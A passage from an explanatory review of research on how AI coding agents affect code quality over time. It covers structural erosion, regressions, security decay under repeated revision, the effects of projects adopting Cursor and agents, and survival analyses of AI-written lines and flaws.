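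An agent can scatter Python-specific instructions throughout the program at stage 1 and still pass every test. At stages 2 and 5, it then has to either rewrite much of the program or add exceptions to the existing code. In one solution, most of the decisions ended up in a single function, where one loop chained together a branch for each kind of rule and each source of matches.

Orlanski and colleagues measure this concentration as "structural erosion". They start from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through it and so rises with every branch, and calculate

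mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the program's total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and nine with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 200/380, or 53%. If an agent adds 21 lines and five branches to the large function, its mass becomes 275 and erosion rises to 60%. Putting the same lines in a new function with a complexity of 5 instead would reduce erosion to about 50%.

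Erosion rose during 77% of the attempts. One function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, partly because Opus gave each of seven command-line options its own nearly identical pair of branches. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy, rose in 75.5% of attempts. No agent solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Those tests include the ones from all earlier stages, so one unrepaired mistake counts against an agent repeatedly. Counting only the tests for the current stage, GPT 5.5 passed every test at 28.1% of the stages.

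Code written by people erodes too. Orlanski and colleagues applied the same measurements to 473 Python repositories and found that erosion rose in 53% of them. Average erosion was 0.34 in the repositories and 0.68 in the agents' code. They also report that erosion increased five times faster per step in the agents' code, but this ratio is hard to interpret because a step is a complete new feature for an agent and the interval between two randomly sampled commits for a repository.

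It is also unclear how much erosion contributes to failures. Between the first and last stages, the pass rate fell from 80% to 62% on tests of error handling, but only from 63% to 58% on hidden tests of ordinary functions. The larger fall is worrying because errors in rarely used error-handling code are typical latent defects. However, pass rates may have fallen because later stages are harder. Researchers could test this by giving an agent a well-organised program at the last stage and seeing whether it does better than with its own code.

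Instructions to avoid common bad habits improved the code, but in most cases its quality still declined from start to finish, though GPT 5.4's improved. The instructions reduced GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but they also reduced the share of stages at which it passed every test from 14.8% to 9.2%. Newer models do not always write better-structured code. Average erosion was lower for GPT 5.5 (0.49) than for GPT 5.2 Codex (0.73), but higher for Claude Opus 4.7 (0.76) than for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.70). GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7 were among the newest models in the test, and companies have since released stronger ones.

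### Agents that maintain existing programs

At work, AI agents often have to change programs that people wrote. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 100 tasks built from the histories of 68 Python repositories. Each task starts from an old version of a program and aims for a later one, which the developers took an average of 233 days and 71 commits to reach. One AI agent, the "architect", looks at the tests that the current code fails and writes up to five requirements. A second, the "programmer", edits the code to meet them. A separate system runs the tests, and the cycle repeats up to 20 times.

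Chen and colleagues first score the program after each round. A program that has gained half of the additional passing tests it needs scores 0.5, and one that passes fewer tests than at the start gets a negative score. If *a*ᵢ is the score after round *i*, the overall result is a weighted average:

EvoScore = Σ γⁱ*a*ᵢ / Σ γⁱ

With γ = 1 every round counts equally, and with a larger γ the later rounds count more. For example, an agent that scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5 over three rounds averages 0.6 with γ = 1, the same as an agent that scores 0.6 every round. With γ = 2, the first agent's average drops to 0.54 and the second's stays at 0.6. A larger γ therefore penalises early gains that do not last. Chen and colleagues found that the rankings of the MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek models fell as γ increased, while those of the Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose.

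A regression is a change that makes a previously passing test fail. Most of the 20 models completed a task without a regression less than a quarter of the time, and only two, both Claude Opus models, did so more than half the time. The risk from any single change can still be small, since an agent with a 7% chance of breaking something in each round would get through 20 rounds without a regression only 23% of the time. The rules also made regressions more likely, because neither agent was allowed to run the tests before submitting its work. Chen and colleagues do not report how often the real developers broke tests over the same 71 commits.

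A regression that a test reveals immediately isn't a latent defect, so the result is a concern mainly for projects with few tests, where the same mistakes would go unnoticed until a user ran into them.

It is unclear whether agents cause more regressions in later rounds. The regression rate rose with the number of rounds for 12 of the 20 models, but if rises and falls were equally likely, at least 12 of the 20 models would show a rise about one time in four. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents solve the easy requirements first and then resort to trial and error on the harder ones. If so, a rise would not show that the code itself had become harder to change.

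There is firmer evidence that AI-written code can look better than it is. On tasks that the models solved, 15 of the 20 models scored better than the human developers on Pylint, a static-analysis tool that checks conventions such as naming and line length, but all 20 scored worse on the Maintainability Index, which takes complexity into account. A reviewer who skims the code for tidiness would probably miss this difference. However, newer models always had higher EvoScores than older ones from the same company, and models released in 2026 improved the most, so the benchmark does not suggest that poor maintenance is a fixed limit of coding agents.

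### Security after repeated revision

Shukla and colleagues tested whether secure code stays secure when an AI repeatedly revises it. They took ten short programs in C and Java that had passed expert review and several static-analysis tools, and gave them to GPT-4o with one of four kinds of request: make the code faster, add features, make it more secure, or simply improve it. They then gave GPT-4o its own output with another request of the same kind, and so on for ten rounds, with no human corrections in between. This produced 400 versions, which they checked with static analysis and by hand.

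One program initially allocated memory safely. When asked to make it faster, GPT-4o removed a bounds check in the first round and introduced unsafe reuse of memory by the third. By the seventh, it had written its own memory manager, with several errors that made the program use memory after releasing it. A reader who saw only that round's changes might have thought the memory manager sophisticated without knowing that the original program was safe.

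The average number of vulnerabilities per program was 2.1 in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds 3 to 7 and 6.2 in rounds 8 to 10. The increase appears to have slowed, from 2.6 between the early and middle rounds to 1.5 between the middle and late ones, although Shukla and colleagues describe it as an acceleration. In their abstract, they report a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but they don't give the starting count for this percentage. It cannot refer to the original programs, because those had no known vulnerabilities.

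Requests for new features led to 158 vulnerabilities, compared with 124 for speed, 67 for unspecified improvements and 38 for security. Even when asked for better security, GPT-4o made a program more secure overall in only 27% of rounds, mostly early ones. It often replaced standard cryptographic functions with its own versions or added layers of protection that did not fit together. Vulnerabilities were also more common where complexity had increased, even after Shukla and colleagues controlled for the kind of request and the number of rounds. This is some reason to think the erosion in *SlopCodeBench* could eventually affect security, although the experiment did not vary complexity on its own.

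The 400 versions are less evidence than they seem, because they all descend from ten programs and each was based on the one before. GPT-4o is also an old model, and most developers would not attempt ten consecutive revisions without review. No human programmers received the same requests for comparison. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (2026), which extends the design to code that configures servers and cloud services, notes that security regressions are well documented in traditional software too. Shukla and colleagues show that flaws can accumulate when an AI revises code unchecked, but not how much of this is specific to AI.

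### What happens to the programmer's understanding

All of this makes human review more valuable, but using AI may also affect how well people can review code. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a randomized trial in which software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library with or without AI assistance. The library handles asynchronous programming, in which a program does other work while it waits for, for example, a reply from a server. The developers then took a quiz on the concepts they had used.

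Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a fairly large gap that chance alone would rarely produce (Cohen's *d* = 0.738, p = 0.01). The AI group finished the task in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that was not statistically significant. The largest gap in scores was on debugging. One likely reason is that the group without AI got more practice at it. According to the news site PPC Land, they ran into three times as many errors during the task, some of them specific to the library and directly related to the quiz questions.

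A reviewer has to notice that code is wrong and understand why. If programmers who learn with AI are worse at this, they will remove a smaller share of the defects they review. In the invented company with 9 new defects a week, if reviewers removed 4% of the defects each week instead of 5%, the stock of defects would rise from 180 to 225.

The trial does not show that this happens. Participants took the quiz minutes after the task, so it measured what they had learned, not what they remembered months later. They did not review anyone else's code, and slower learners may catch up with experience. Everyone was learning something new, so the trial cannot show whether AI weakens skills that people already have, as researchers have investigated among doctors. The Decoder's *AI coding tools hurt learning unless you ask why, Anthropic study finds* reports the researchers' concern that code-review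 skills could deteriorate over time, but that is a prediction. The researchers could test it by asking both groups to find planted defects in unfamiliar code several months later.

How people used the AI also seems to matter. Those who handed it the whole task learned almost nothing, according to The Decoder, while PPC Land reports an average score of 86% for a group who had the AI write code and then checked that they understood it. But the participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or experienced to begin with, and might have done well on the quiz anyway.

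## Project-level studies of code quality after AI adoption

The experiments on AI-written code lasted a few hours or a few artificial rounds of revision. To see what happens over months, researchers compare real projects before and after their developers take up an AI tool. Open-source projects are suitable because anyone can download and scan old versions of the code. But programs also grow without AI, and larger programs usually have more flaws, so a simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute flaws from ordinary growth to the tool.

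### Separating the tool's effect from ordinary growth

Difference-in-differences estimates a tool's effect by comparing the change in projects that adopted it with the change in similar projects that did not. Suppose that adopters average 200 static-analysis warnings at adoption and 312 six months later, a rise of 56%. Over the same period, the comparison projects go from 250 to 300, a rise of 20%. If the adopters' warnings had also risen by 20%, they would have 240. The estimated effect is the additional 72 warnings, an increase of 30% over 240.

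This is correct only if, without the tool, the adopters would have changed at the same rate as the comparison projects, which researchers call the parallel trends assumption. Researchers can check whether the two groups changed at the same rate before adoption, but they cannot observe what the adopters would have done without the tool. For example, a team might start using an AI editor in the same month that it begins a large new feature, and researchers using this method would then attribute all the extra code to the editor.

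An interrupted time series can use the adopters' own earlier trend as the baseline instead of comparison projects. If their warnings had been rising by 5 a month, six more months would bring them to 230, so 312 is 36% above that projection. The method can also separate a sudden jump from a faster trend. The count might jump from 200 to 240 at adoption, then rise by 12 a month instead of 5. Its weakness is that any other change at the same time looks like an effect of AI. If the scanner's makers added new rules that month, the extra warnings would be blamed on the AI tool. Comparison projects scanned with the same rules would also show extra warnings, which would reveal the mistake.

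### What happened after projects adopted Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor that can change many files at once, with 1,380 that did not. The researchers dated adoption from the first commit of a file containing standing instructions for Cursor, such as ".cursorrules". They chose comparison projects that used the same main programming language and, judging by their age and recent activity, had been about equally likely to adopt Cursor. They then fitted a model to the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, and compared the predictions with what happened.

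In the first month, adopters made 55% more commits than predicted and added 281% more lines of code. By the third month, the gain in speed had disappeared. On average over all the months after adoption, adopters added 29% more lines but did not make significantly more commits.

The rise in warnings and complexity lasted. SonarQube, a static-analysis program, reported 30% more warnings than predicted and 42% more "cognitive complexity", a score for how hard code is to follow. The score counts branches and loops, with extra points for those nested inside others. Three conditions in a row score 3, while three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. The share of duplicated lines did not change significantly.

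Some of this pattern, a brief rise in output followed by a lasting rise in warnings and complexity, would appear even if Cursor wrote code of ordinary quality. Output is counted afresh each month, whereas warnings and complexity are totals for the whole program. For example, a project of 10,000 lines that normally adds 1,000 a month might add 3,800 in one month and then return to its normal rate. It would end that month about 25% larger than it would otherwise have been and, at the same quality per line, would have about 25% more warnings.

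Hao He and colleagues accept much of this objection. Their main model controls for lines of code, which should remove some of the effect of growth. But in a second model, which also accounts for the previous month's figures, Cursor has no significant effect on warnings beyond what program size explains, though it still increases complexity by about 9%. They conclude that Cursor makes code inherently more complex but may not produce more warnings than developers would if they wrote as much code without it.

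Even so, the extra warnings matter, because the failure rate in the stock model depends on the total number of defects, not the number per thousand lines. Somebody also has to maintain the additional code.

The result also depends on the statistical method. The appendix to He and colleagues' paper reports a well-known alternative that estimates the effect separately for each month's adopters and then averages the results. By this method, warnings fell by 10% and complexity by 4%, but neither change was statistically significant. He and colleagues suggest that many of the monthly groups, with fewer than 100 projects each, were too small for this method to detect a real effect. Small groups would explain a wide margin of error, but the 95% confidence interval for complexity, calculated from the printed standard error, runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 20%, which excludes the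 main estimate of a 42% rise. The two methods also adjust for different things, since the alternative uses only information from before a project adopted AI. He and colleagues prefer their main method because it pools more data, but they advise caution about the findings on quality. The burst of added code appears with both methods.

The configuration files are also an imperfect sign of use. A ".cursorrules" file shows that somebody tried Cursor, not that the whole team kept using it, and developers can use Cursor without committing one. Some comparison projects probably used other AI tools as well. Misclassified projects would usually make the effect look smaller than it is. Consistent with this, warnings and complexity rose more in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files also made at least 80% of the commits.

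It is less clear whether the results apply to companies. Half of the Cursor projects had three contributors or fewer, and at least a quarter had no more than one, so the code often had no possible reviewer except its author. A company may require a second reader and automated tests, which would catch some of the problems. It may also require staff to keep using a tool that volunteers would have dropped, and so accumulate more AI-written code. The Cursor study did not measure review in any of the projects, so its results describe AI-assisted code in general, an unknown share of which was unreviewed.

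The tools studied are also old. The projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and Cursor's agent, which can work through a task by itself, became the default only in February 2025. The estimated effects on warnings and complexity were slightly weaker in some later groups of adopters, perhaps because the AI models had improved or because the projects differed.

### Whether debt slows later work

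He and colleagues propose that a feedback loop explains why the speed gain fades. In this loop, Cursor helps developers write more code, the larger program contains more warnings and complexity, and these slow the developers down in later months. To test the last step, they modelled how the number of lines a project adds in a month depends on its complexity the month before. Since busy periods can affect both complexity and the number of lines added, they used complexity from earlier months to isolate the part that current events could not have influenced.

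If both quantities are logarithms, as in their main analysis, the result is that multiplying a program's complexity by *k* multiplies the lines added next month by

*k*^(−0.718)

Doubling the complexity would therefore reduce output by about 39%. He et al. report 64.5%, which does not follow from this coefficient. In the same model, Cursor itself multiplies output by an estimated 2.84 when complexity stays the same. Complexity would have to rise to about 4.3 times its original level to cancel that gain.

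The measured rise was 42%, which by this formula would reduce output by about 22%. Adopters would still be writing more than twice as much code as before, yet their actual gain had vanished by the third month, so the loop can explain only a small part of the decline. He and colleagues suspect that many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, ran into tasks it did badly, and then used it less or stopped. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor files. This fits their suspicion, although people also tend to edit such files when they are busy with a project.

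If developers abandoned Cursor, the warnings stayed because nobody cleaned them up. This is accumulation, but much less alarming than a self-reinforcing cycle.

### Coding agents and earlier AI editors

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026), Agarwal, He and Vasilescu applied the same method to projects that received pull requests from coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Devin. They dated adoption from the first agent-written pull request and included only projects with at least ten such pull requests, which is better evidence of use than a configuration file. Most of the projects adopted agents in the spring and summer of 2025. In 401 projects, the agent was the first visible AI tool. Another 117 had already used an AI editor or assistant, such as Cursor or GitHub Copilot.

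| Average change after adoption | Cursor | Agent as first AI tool | Agent after an AI editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits | +3% (n.s.) | +36% | +3% (n.s.) |
| Lines added | +29% | +77% | −6% (n.s.) |
| Warnings | +30% | +18% | +19% (n.s.) |
| Cognitive complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

"N.s." means not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues summarise the results for agents as rises of about 18% in warnings and 39% in complexity, roughly the averages of their two groups.

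The projects new to AI provide some evidence against a strong feedback loop. Their complexity was 21% above the prediction in the month of adoption and about 49% above it by the fifth month, which looks like a gradual decline in code quality. But they added at least 49% more lines than predicted throughout the six months that Agarwal and colleagues followed them. If complexity was slowing these developers down, it had not yet cancelled the gain.

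The projects that already used an AI editor fit the loop better. They gained speed only briefly, and by the sixth month they were adding about 61% fewer lines than predicted while their complexity remained high. However, their complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first pull request from an agent, so agents cannot have caused all of it. This group also had only 73 comparison projects. The projects already using an AI editor were more popular and received more pull requests, and Agarwal and colleagues suggest that reviewing and integrating the agents' changes may have taken up the time saved in writing them.

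### Projects that write instructions for their AI tools

*A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the projects in the agent study by whether they had committed instructions for their AI tools, such as coding standards or rules about what an agent may change. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose by 53% in those without instructions and 27% in those with them, while warnings rose by 24% and 14% respectively. The projects with instructions also added more code (69% more lines than predicted, compared with 48%), so slower growth does not explain their smaller rise in complexity.

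The difference may still be due to chance. If the two estimates for complexity are independent, the gap between them is about 1.3 times its standard error, and gaps of that size are common when there is no real difference. For warnings, the gap is about 0.8 times its standard error. Independence is only an approximation because both groups share the same comparison projects.

A more serious problem with crediting the instructions is timing. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues classified the projects by the files they contained in November 2025, at the end of the study. Of the projects with instructions in this group, only 3.8% had committed any before they adopted an agent. Some teams may have written theirs because the code was getting worse, which would make instructions look less useful than they are. Other teams may have been more careful and also reviewed more code, or may have used better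 AI models. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call their results "hypothesis-generating" for such reasons.

Orlanski and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence that instructions can help, because they gave agents the same problems with and without instructions. But those agents worked alone. In real projects, the choice of agent may matter as much as the instructions. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and reports that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, agents differed more from one another than from people.

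### Studies that found little or no decline

Niemeyer and Wessel (2026), in *GenAI's Hidden Cost*, used an interrupted time series to study how generative AI affected technical debt in 1,091 open-source Python projects. Code debt, which usually means flaws in individual passages of code, began to grow faster in small and medium-sized projects but stayed stable in large ones. In large projects, architectural debt, which concerns how the main parts of a program fit together, decreased at a faster rate, while design debt, which usually refers to the structure of classes and functions, increased.

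Large projects may have more reviewers and stricter rules for accepting changes. They also have so much existing code that AI-written additions may hardly affect the total. Either way, a single figure for "the effect of AI on technical debt" would be misleading, because AI might help reorganise a program while making parts of it worse.

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Conversation to Contribution*, studied 608 projects whose developers had saved their conversations with AI assistants in the repository. They measured signs closer to actual failures, namely bug fixes, issues labelled as bugs, and failures of the automated checks that run when a developer submits a change. An interrupted time series analysis showed no reliable worsening in any of these measures. On average, 29.1% of the checks failed before adoption and 27.4% afterwards.

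Fang and colleagues found that bug fixes rose from 9.6% of commits to 16.9%. They attribute this mostly to a drop in other work, because the average number of commits fell from 19.2 a month to 7.7 and the number of fixes did not rise significantly. The average time to resolve an issue also rose, from about 10 days to 29. This could mean that the programs had become harder to maintain, or only that their developers had lost interest.

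This is only slightly reassuring, because the study had no comparison group of projects that didn't adopt AI. Most of the projects also had no issues labelled as bugs either before or after adoption, perhaps because they had few users. The estimated immediate rise of 13% in bug fixes was too uncertain to distinguish from no change.

### Why higher complexity is weak evidence of failure

Most of the new warnings after projects adopted Cursor had little to do with failures. He et al. sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings from these projects into categories and compared the monthly number of new warnings per project. Warnings about naming rose from 12 to 33, and those about leftovers such as unused variables rose from 7 to 23. Logic errors rose from 7.6 to 9.7 and security problems from 1.8 to 3.8. These two increases account for about 4% of the total increase. Warnings about concurrency, where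 parts of a program running at the same time can interfere with each other, fell from 5.0 to 3.1, although such errors are often hard to trigger. The sample was incomplete and had no comparison group, so the exact numbers mean little, but a 30% rise in warnings clearly does not mean that dangerous defects also rose by 30%.

Badly named variables and nested conditions mainly make work harder for the next person who has to change the code. They are reasonable evidence that maintainability is declining, as long as the scores reflect what programmers find difficult. Toolmakers designed the scores for human-written code, and He and colleagues note that it's an open question whether the scores are fair to AI-written code. A more direct measure is how long a developer takes to make a typical change. Borg and colleagues measured this in an experiment and found no significant difference after one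 round of AI-assisted work.

Counts of the repairs that follow a large change are also ambiguous. In *When Post-Anchor Metrics Fail*, Craig, Barlog and colleagues (2026) examined 308 projects that showed signs of AI use. In each project, they chose what appeared to be an important structural change, such as a new connection to an outside service, and compared the ten commits before it with the ten after. Tests, fixes and similar work were no more common after the change than before it or around other commits. Two people then read 100 of these cases and found only three in which later work made up for something missing from the original change. In 45, the chosen change was not structural. The readers agreed only moderately, so the figure of three is rough, but most of the work that looks like repair was evidently routine maintenance.

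Complex code harms users only if a programmer misunderstands it, makes a mistake, and releases that mistake to users who then trigger it. The studies by He, Agarwal and Denisov-Blanch and their colleagues measured the code itself and the speed of later work, mostly within six months of adoption. Most of the harm would happen outside the repository. If a business runs an open-source program and loses a day's orders because of a bug, the repository will have no record of it unless somebody reports it, and the report may not include what was lost or which change introduced the bug. Studies that follow individual AI-written lines can trace a bug to its origin, but finding out how it affected users requires records from the people who run the software.

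## Studies that follow AI-written lines and flaws over time

Researchers follow individual flaws or lines from the commit that added them, because a project's total number of warnings doesn't show whether the same flaws stay in the code for years or new ones keep replacing those that people fix. Some check whether a flaw is still in the program months later. Others measure how long a line lasts before somebody changes or deletes it, and compare AI-written lines with human ones. These line lifetimes don't measure how long flaws last, since most lines contain no flaw and most changes to a line are not repairs.

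### Tracing a flaw to the latest version

For *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and colleagues searched public GitHub projects with at least 100 stars (roughly, users' bookmarks) for commits labelled as the work of GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They analysed about 302,600 commits from 6,299 repositories, looking only at Python, JavaScript and TypeScript files and leaving out tests and documentation. They traced each flaw in four steps:

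1. They ran static analysis on each changed file as it stood just before the commit, and again just after it.
2. They matched the warnings in the two versions. If the same rule gave the same message at the same or a nearby line, they treated it as an old warning.
3. They counted a warning that appeared only afterwards as introduced, provided that it was on a line the commit had changed. They counted one that appeared only before the commit as fixed.
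4. They looked for each introduced issue in the latest version of the repository, even if somebody had renamed the file. If the same rule flagged similar surrounding code, the issue had survived.

Suppose a file has a warning about an unused variable on line 40. An AI commit inserts three lines near the top, and the scanner now reports an unused variable on line 43 and an unsafe database query on line 21. The unused variable warning is the old one, moved down three lines, so only the query counts as introduced by the commit.

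Liu and colleagues found 484,366 issues introduced by AI-written code. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, patterns that make code harder to understand or change. Correctness issues, which can make a program fail when it runs, made up 6.0%, and security issues made up 4.7%. In Microsoft's data-formulator, for example, Copilot wrote a database query that included a table name supplied by the user. An attacker might have been able to replace the name with commands. The query stayed in the repository for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote it.

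Only 9.1% of commits introduced any issues, and those commits introduced 17.5 each on average. The total issue count overstates the number of separate mistakes, because an agent that refers to one missing variable in 30 places creates 30 issues that a single edit may fix.

### How many flaws remain

Liu and colleagues could track 464,900 of the issues, and 22.7% of these were still in the latest version.

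| Time since the commit | Issues tracked | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| More than 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| Less than 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |

In the youngest group, 21.3% of the issues remain, and in the oldest, 22.8%. If people removed flaws at a constant rate, far fewer would remain in the older groups. For example, if the issues in the youngest group are six weeks old on average, people would have to remove about 64% of the remaining issues every month to leave only 21.3%, and after nine months practically none would be left. One explanation is that most flaws that disappear do so within weeks, and nobody gets round to the rest.

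However, the four groups contain different commits from different projects, so the table doesn't track the same flaws over time. A few very large commits could also shift a group's percentage by several points.

A flaw can also disappear without anyone repairing it. Liu and colleagues count an issue as resolved if somebody deletes or completely rewrites the file, which they note may make their survival rates slightly too low. They also searched branches, which are parallel versions of a project that developers may never merge. If their data include commits from abandoned branches, the flaws in those commits would count as resolved even though they never reached the main program.

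Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% of the warnings pointed to real problems. Their reported accuracy figures imply that their program missed 9 of 48 surviving issues and wrongly reported 6 of 51 resolved ones as surviving. If the error rates were the same in the full data, the true survival rate would be about 16%, not 22.7%. This estimate is rough because the sample is small and, unlike in the full data, nearly half of its issues had survived.

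The number of surviving issues across thousands of projects grew from a few hundred in early 2025 to more than 100,000 by February 2026. The number of AI commits grew very quickly in the same period, so the total would have risen even if people had become better at removing flaws. The total also does not show whether unresolved flaws were building up in a typical project.

### Flaws that AI commits remove

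AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 removed, 432,748 added). They added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed, and also added more correctness issues than they fixed. Liu and colleagues suggest that code smells follow simple, repetitive patterns, while security and correctness require understanding how the program works. If so, a team that uses AI for clean-up could see its total warnings fall while the more dangerous ones increase.

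The counting rule makes the balance look somewhat better than it is, because a warning counts as fixed if it disappears from anywhere in the file, but as introduced only if it is on a changed line. But many of the security warnings may be harmless. Of the 22,687 that AI commits introduced, 8,677 concern code that builds a file path from parts, which is dangerous only if an outsider controls one of the parts.

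### No comparison with human code

Liu and colleagues did not include a human baseline. They explain that developers often use AI without labeling it, so a set of supposedly human commits would contain an unknown amount of AI-written code.

The study has no baseline for human-written code, so it shows that many AI-introduced flaws persist, but not that they persist longer than human ones. If 35% of comparable human flaws survived, a rate of 22.7% would mean that people clean up AI-written code more thoroughly, whereas if only 10% did, it would mean that AI adds unusually persistent flaws. Earlier research by Tufano and colleagues, which Liu and colleagues cite, found that code smells in human-written programs can also last a long time. Human commits might also add more security issues than they fix, because new features add code.

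One partial remedy would be to apply the same method to commits from 2019, before AI coding assistants were common, and check each project about a year later. Humans almost certainly wrote that code, though projects may have reviewed and scanned it differently then.

### Survival curves and hazard ratios

Studies that compare AI and human code usually follow lines of code rather than flaws. They use survival analysis, a method from medicine for studying how long patients live. A line "survives" until somebody changes or deletes it.

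Many lines are still unchanged when a study ends. A Kaplan–Meier survival curve counts each of these for as long as the researchers observed it. Whenever somebody changes a line, the curve is multiplied by the share of the lines still under observation that remain unchanged:

*S*(*t*) = ∏ (1 − *d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of unchanged lines under observation just before time *i*, and *d*ᵢ is the number that people change at that time.

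Suppose researchers follow ten lines. Somebody changes one on day 30, so the curve falls to 9/10, or 90%. Two other lines are recent, so their data end on day 60. On day 90 somebody changes one of the remaining seven, and the curve falls to 0.9 × 6/7, or about 77%. Leaving out the two recent lines would give 75%, and assuming they survived to day 90 would give 80%.

The hazard is the chance that somebody changes a line in the next short period, given that nobody has changed it yet. Suppose people change 2% of the remaining human lines each month. With a hazard ratio of 1.5, they would change 3% of the remaining AI lines. After a year, they would have changed about 22% of the human lines and 31% of the AI lines. With a ratio of 1.11, they would have changed about 24% of the AI lines, and a study could easily miss the difference between that and 22%.

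### Whether people change or repair agent code sooner

*Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) summarises several studies that reached different answers. The early industry evidence came from GitClear, a company that analyses code repositories. It examined about 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and reported that developers were reverting or updating a growing share of them within two weeks. This share rose as AI assistants spread, but GitClear measured it across all the code, so the result doesn't show that AI-written lines caused the rise.

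Popescu and colleagues compared how often commits by people and by five coding agents kept all their added lines after three days, one week and three weeks. Human commits did so more often than those of any agent, although the differences were small. This measure depends on commit size. If each line has a 1% chance of changing, a 10-line commit stays intact 90% of the time and a 100-line commit only 37% of the time.

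In contrast, *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that agents' lines lasted longer than human-written ones. The study compared agent and human code within the same 215 repositories, giving each pull request equal weight, and found a hazard ratio of 0.83 for agent code relative to human code (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93). There was almost no difference in the first two weeks, the period GitClear examined, when the ratio was 1.01, but after 90 days it was 0.65.

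Xia and Miller followed added lines in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. They found no clear evidence that people changed agent code sooner (hazard ratio 1.11, not statistically significant). For changes that repaired defects, the hazard ratio was 1.49.

Repairs are a more direct sign of harm than changes in general. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for pull requests that fixed something and edited at least one of the same files within 30 days of an earlier pull request. Human annotators and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether each one repaired the earlier change. Of the agents' pull requests, 3.68% needed such a repair, compared with 2.34% of those by people. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

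In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' full set of agent pull requests, 22.9% had a possible fix, but the annotators or the model confirmed a fix for only 4.5%. Studies that count every later "fix" to the same file would therefore greatly overstate how often people repair the original change.

Missing human pull requests may also have affected the comparison. The study counted only fixes in AIDev, a dataset that contains hundreds of thousands of agent pull requests but, according to *Will It Survive?*, only 6,618 human ones from 818 repositories. That is about eight per repository over six months, which probably leaves out most of the human work in busy projects. The agent that wrote the code made 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agents' code, while people made 89.1% of those to human code. If AIDev lacks many human pull requests, it also lacks many fixes to human code, and the true difference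 could be smaller than 1.62 suggests.

Half of the fixes arrived within a week, so those defects had little time to do damage, but a study that ends after 30 days cannot detect defects that stay hidden longer. A higher repair rate could also mean that developers test agent code more carefully and find more of its errors.

These results may be compatible. Suppose people later change 30 of 100 agent pull requests and 35 of 100 human ones, but 4 of the changes to agent code and 2 of the changes to human code are repairs. Agent code would then last longer on average but still need twice as many repairs.

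### Counting by line or by pull request

Researchers also have to decide how much a large pull request should count. In an invented example, an agent makes one pull request of 9,000 lines and nine of 100 lines each. People later change 5% of the lines in the large pull request and 40% of the lines in each small one. Human developers make ten pull requests of 100 lines each, and people later change 25% of the lines in each.

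| Way of counting | Agent code changed | Human code changed |
|---|---|---|
| Every line counts equally | 810 of 9,900 lines, or 8% | 250 of 1,000 lines, or 25% |
| Every pull request counts equally | (5% + 9 × 40%) / 10 = 36.5% | 25% |

The agent's code looks about three times as stable as the human code when measured by line, but less stable when measured by pull request. Both calculations are correct, but the per-line result mostly reflects one huge contribution, so the per-pull-request result better describes a typical one.

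A single pull request also had a large effect on the estimate for code written by Devin. It added 36,537 lines to pdfme, a tool for making PDF files. Those lines made up 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the data, and people had changed only 4.8% of them by the end of 2025. Counting every line equally, Rahman and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 0.90 for Devin's code. When they left out the pdfme pull request, this rose to 1.42, though neither estimate was statistically significant. They got 1.19 when they weighted pull requests equally, and 1.56 when they counted each block of consecutive added lines once.

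Counting by line makes sense for someone who wants to know how much code will need rewriting, but a maintainer deciding how carefully to review the next pull request would learn more from weighting pull requests equally.

### The reanalysis of 88 measurements

In their November 2026 reanalysis, Rahman and colleagues tested how much measurement choices matter. They started with the 854,139 lines from *Will It Survive?*, which 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. They fitted 88 survival models, each with a different combination of measurement choices. Half the models covered Devin, and the rest covered Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which they group as "human-supervised" agents.

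Studies that follow lines of code over time need a way to recognise a line after the file around it has changed. Some programs check the original line number, so they may report a change when somebody has only inserted another line above it. In a hand-checked sample, 35.9% of the changes found by line number were real, compared with 98.7% of those found by following the line itself.

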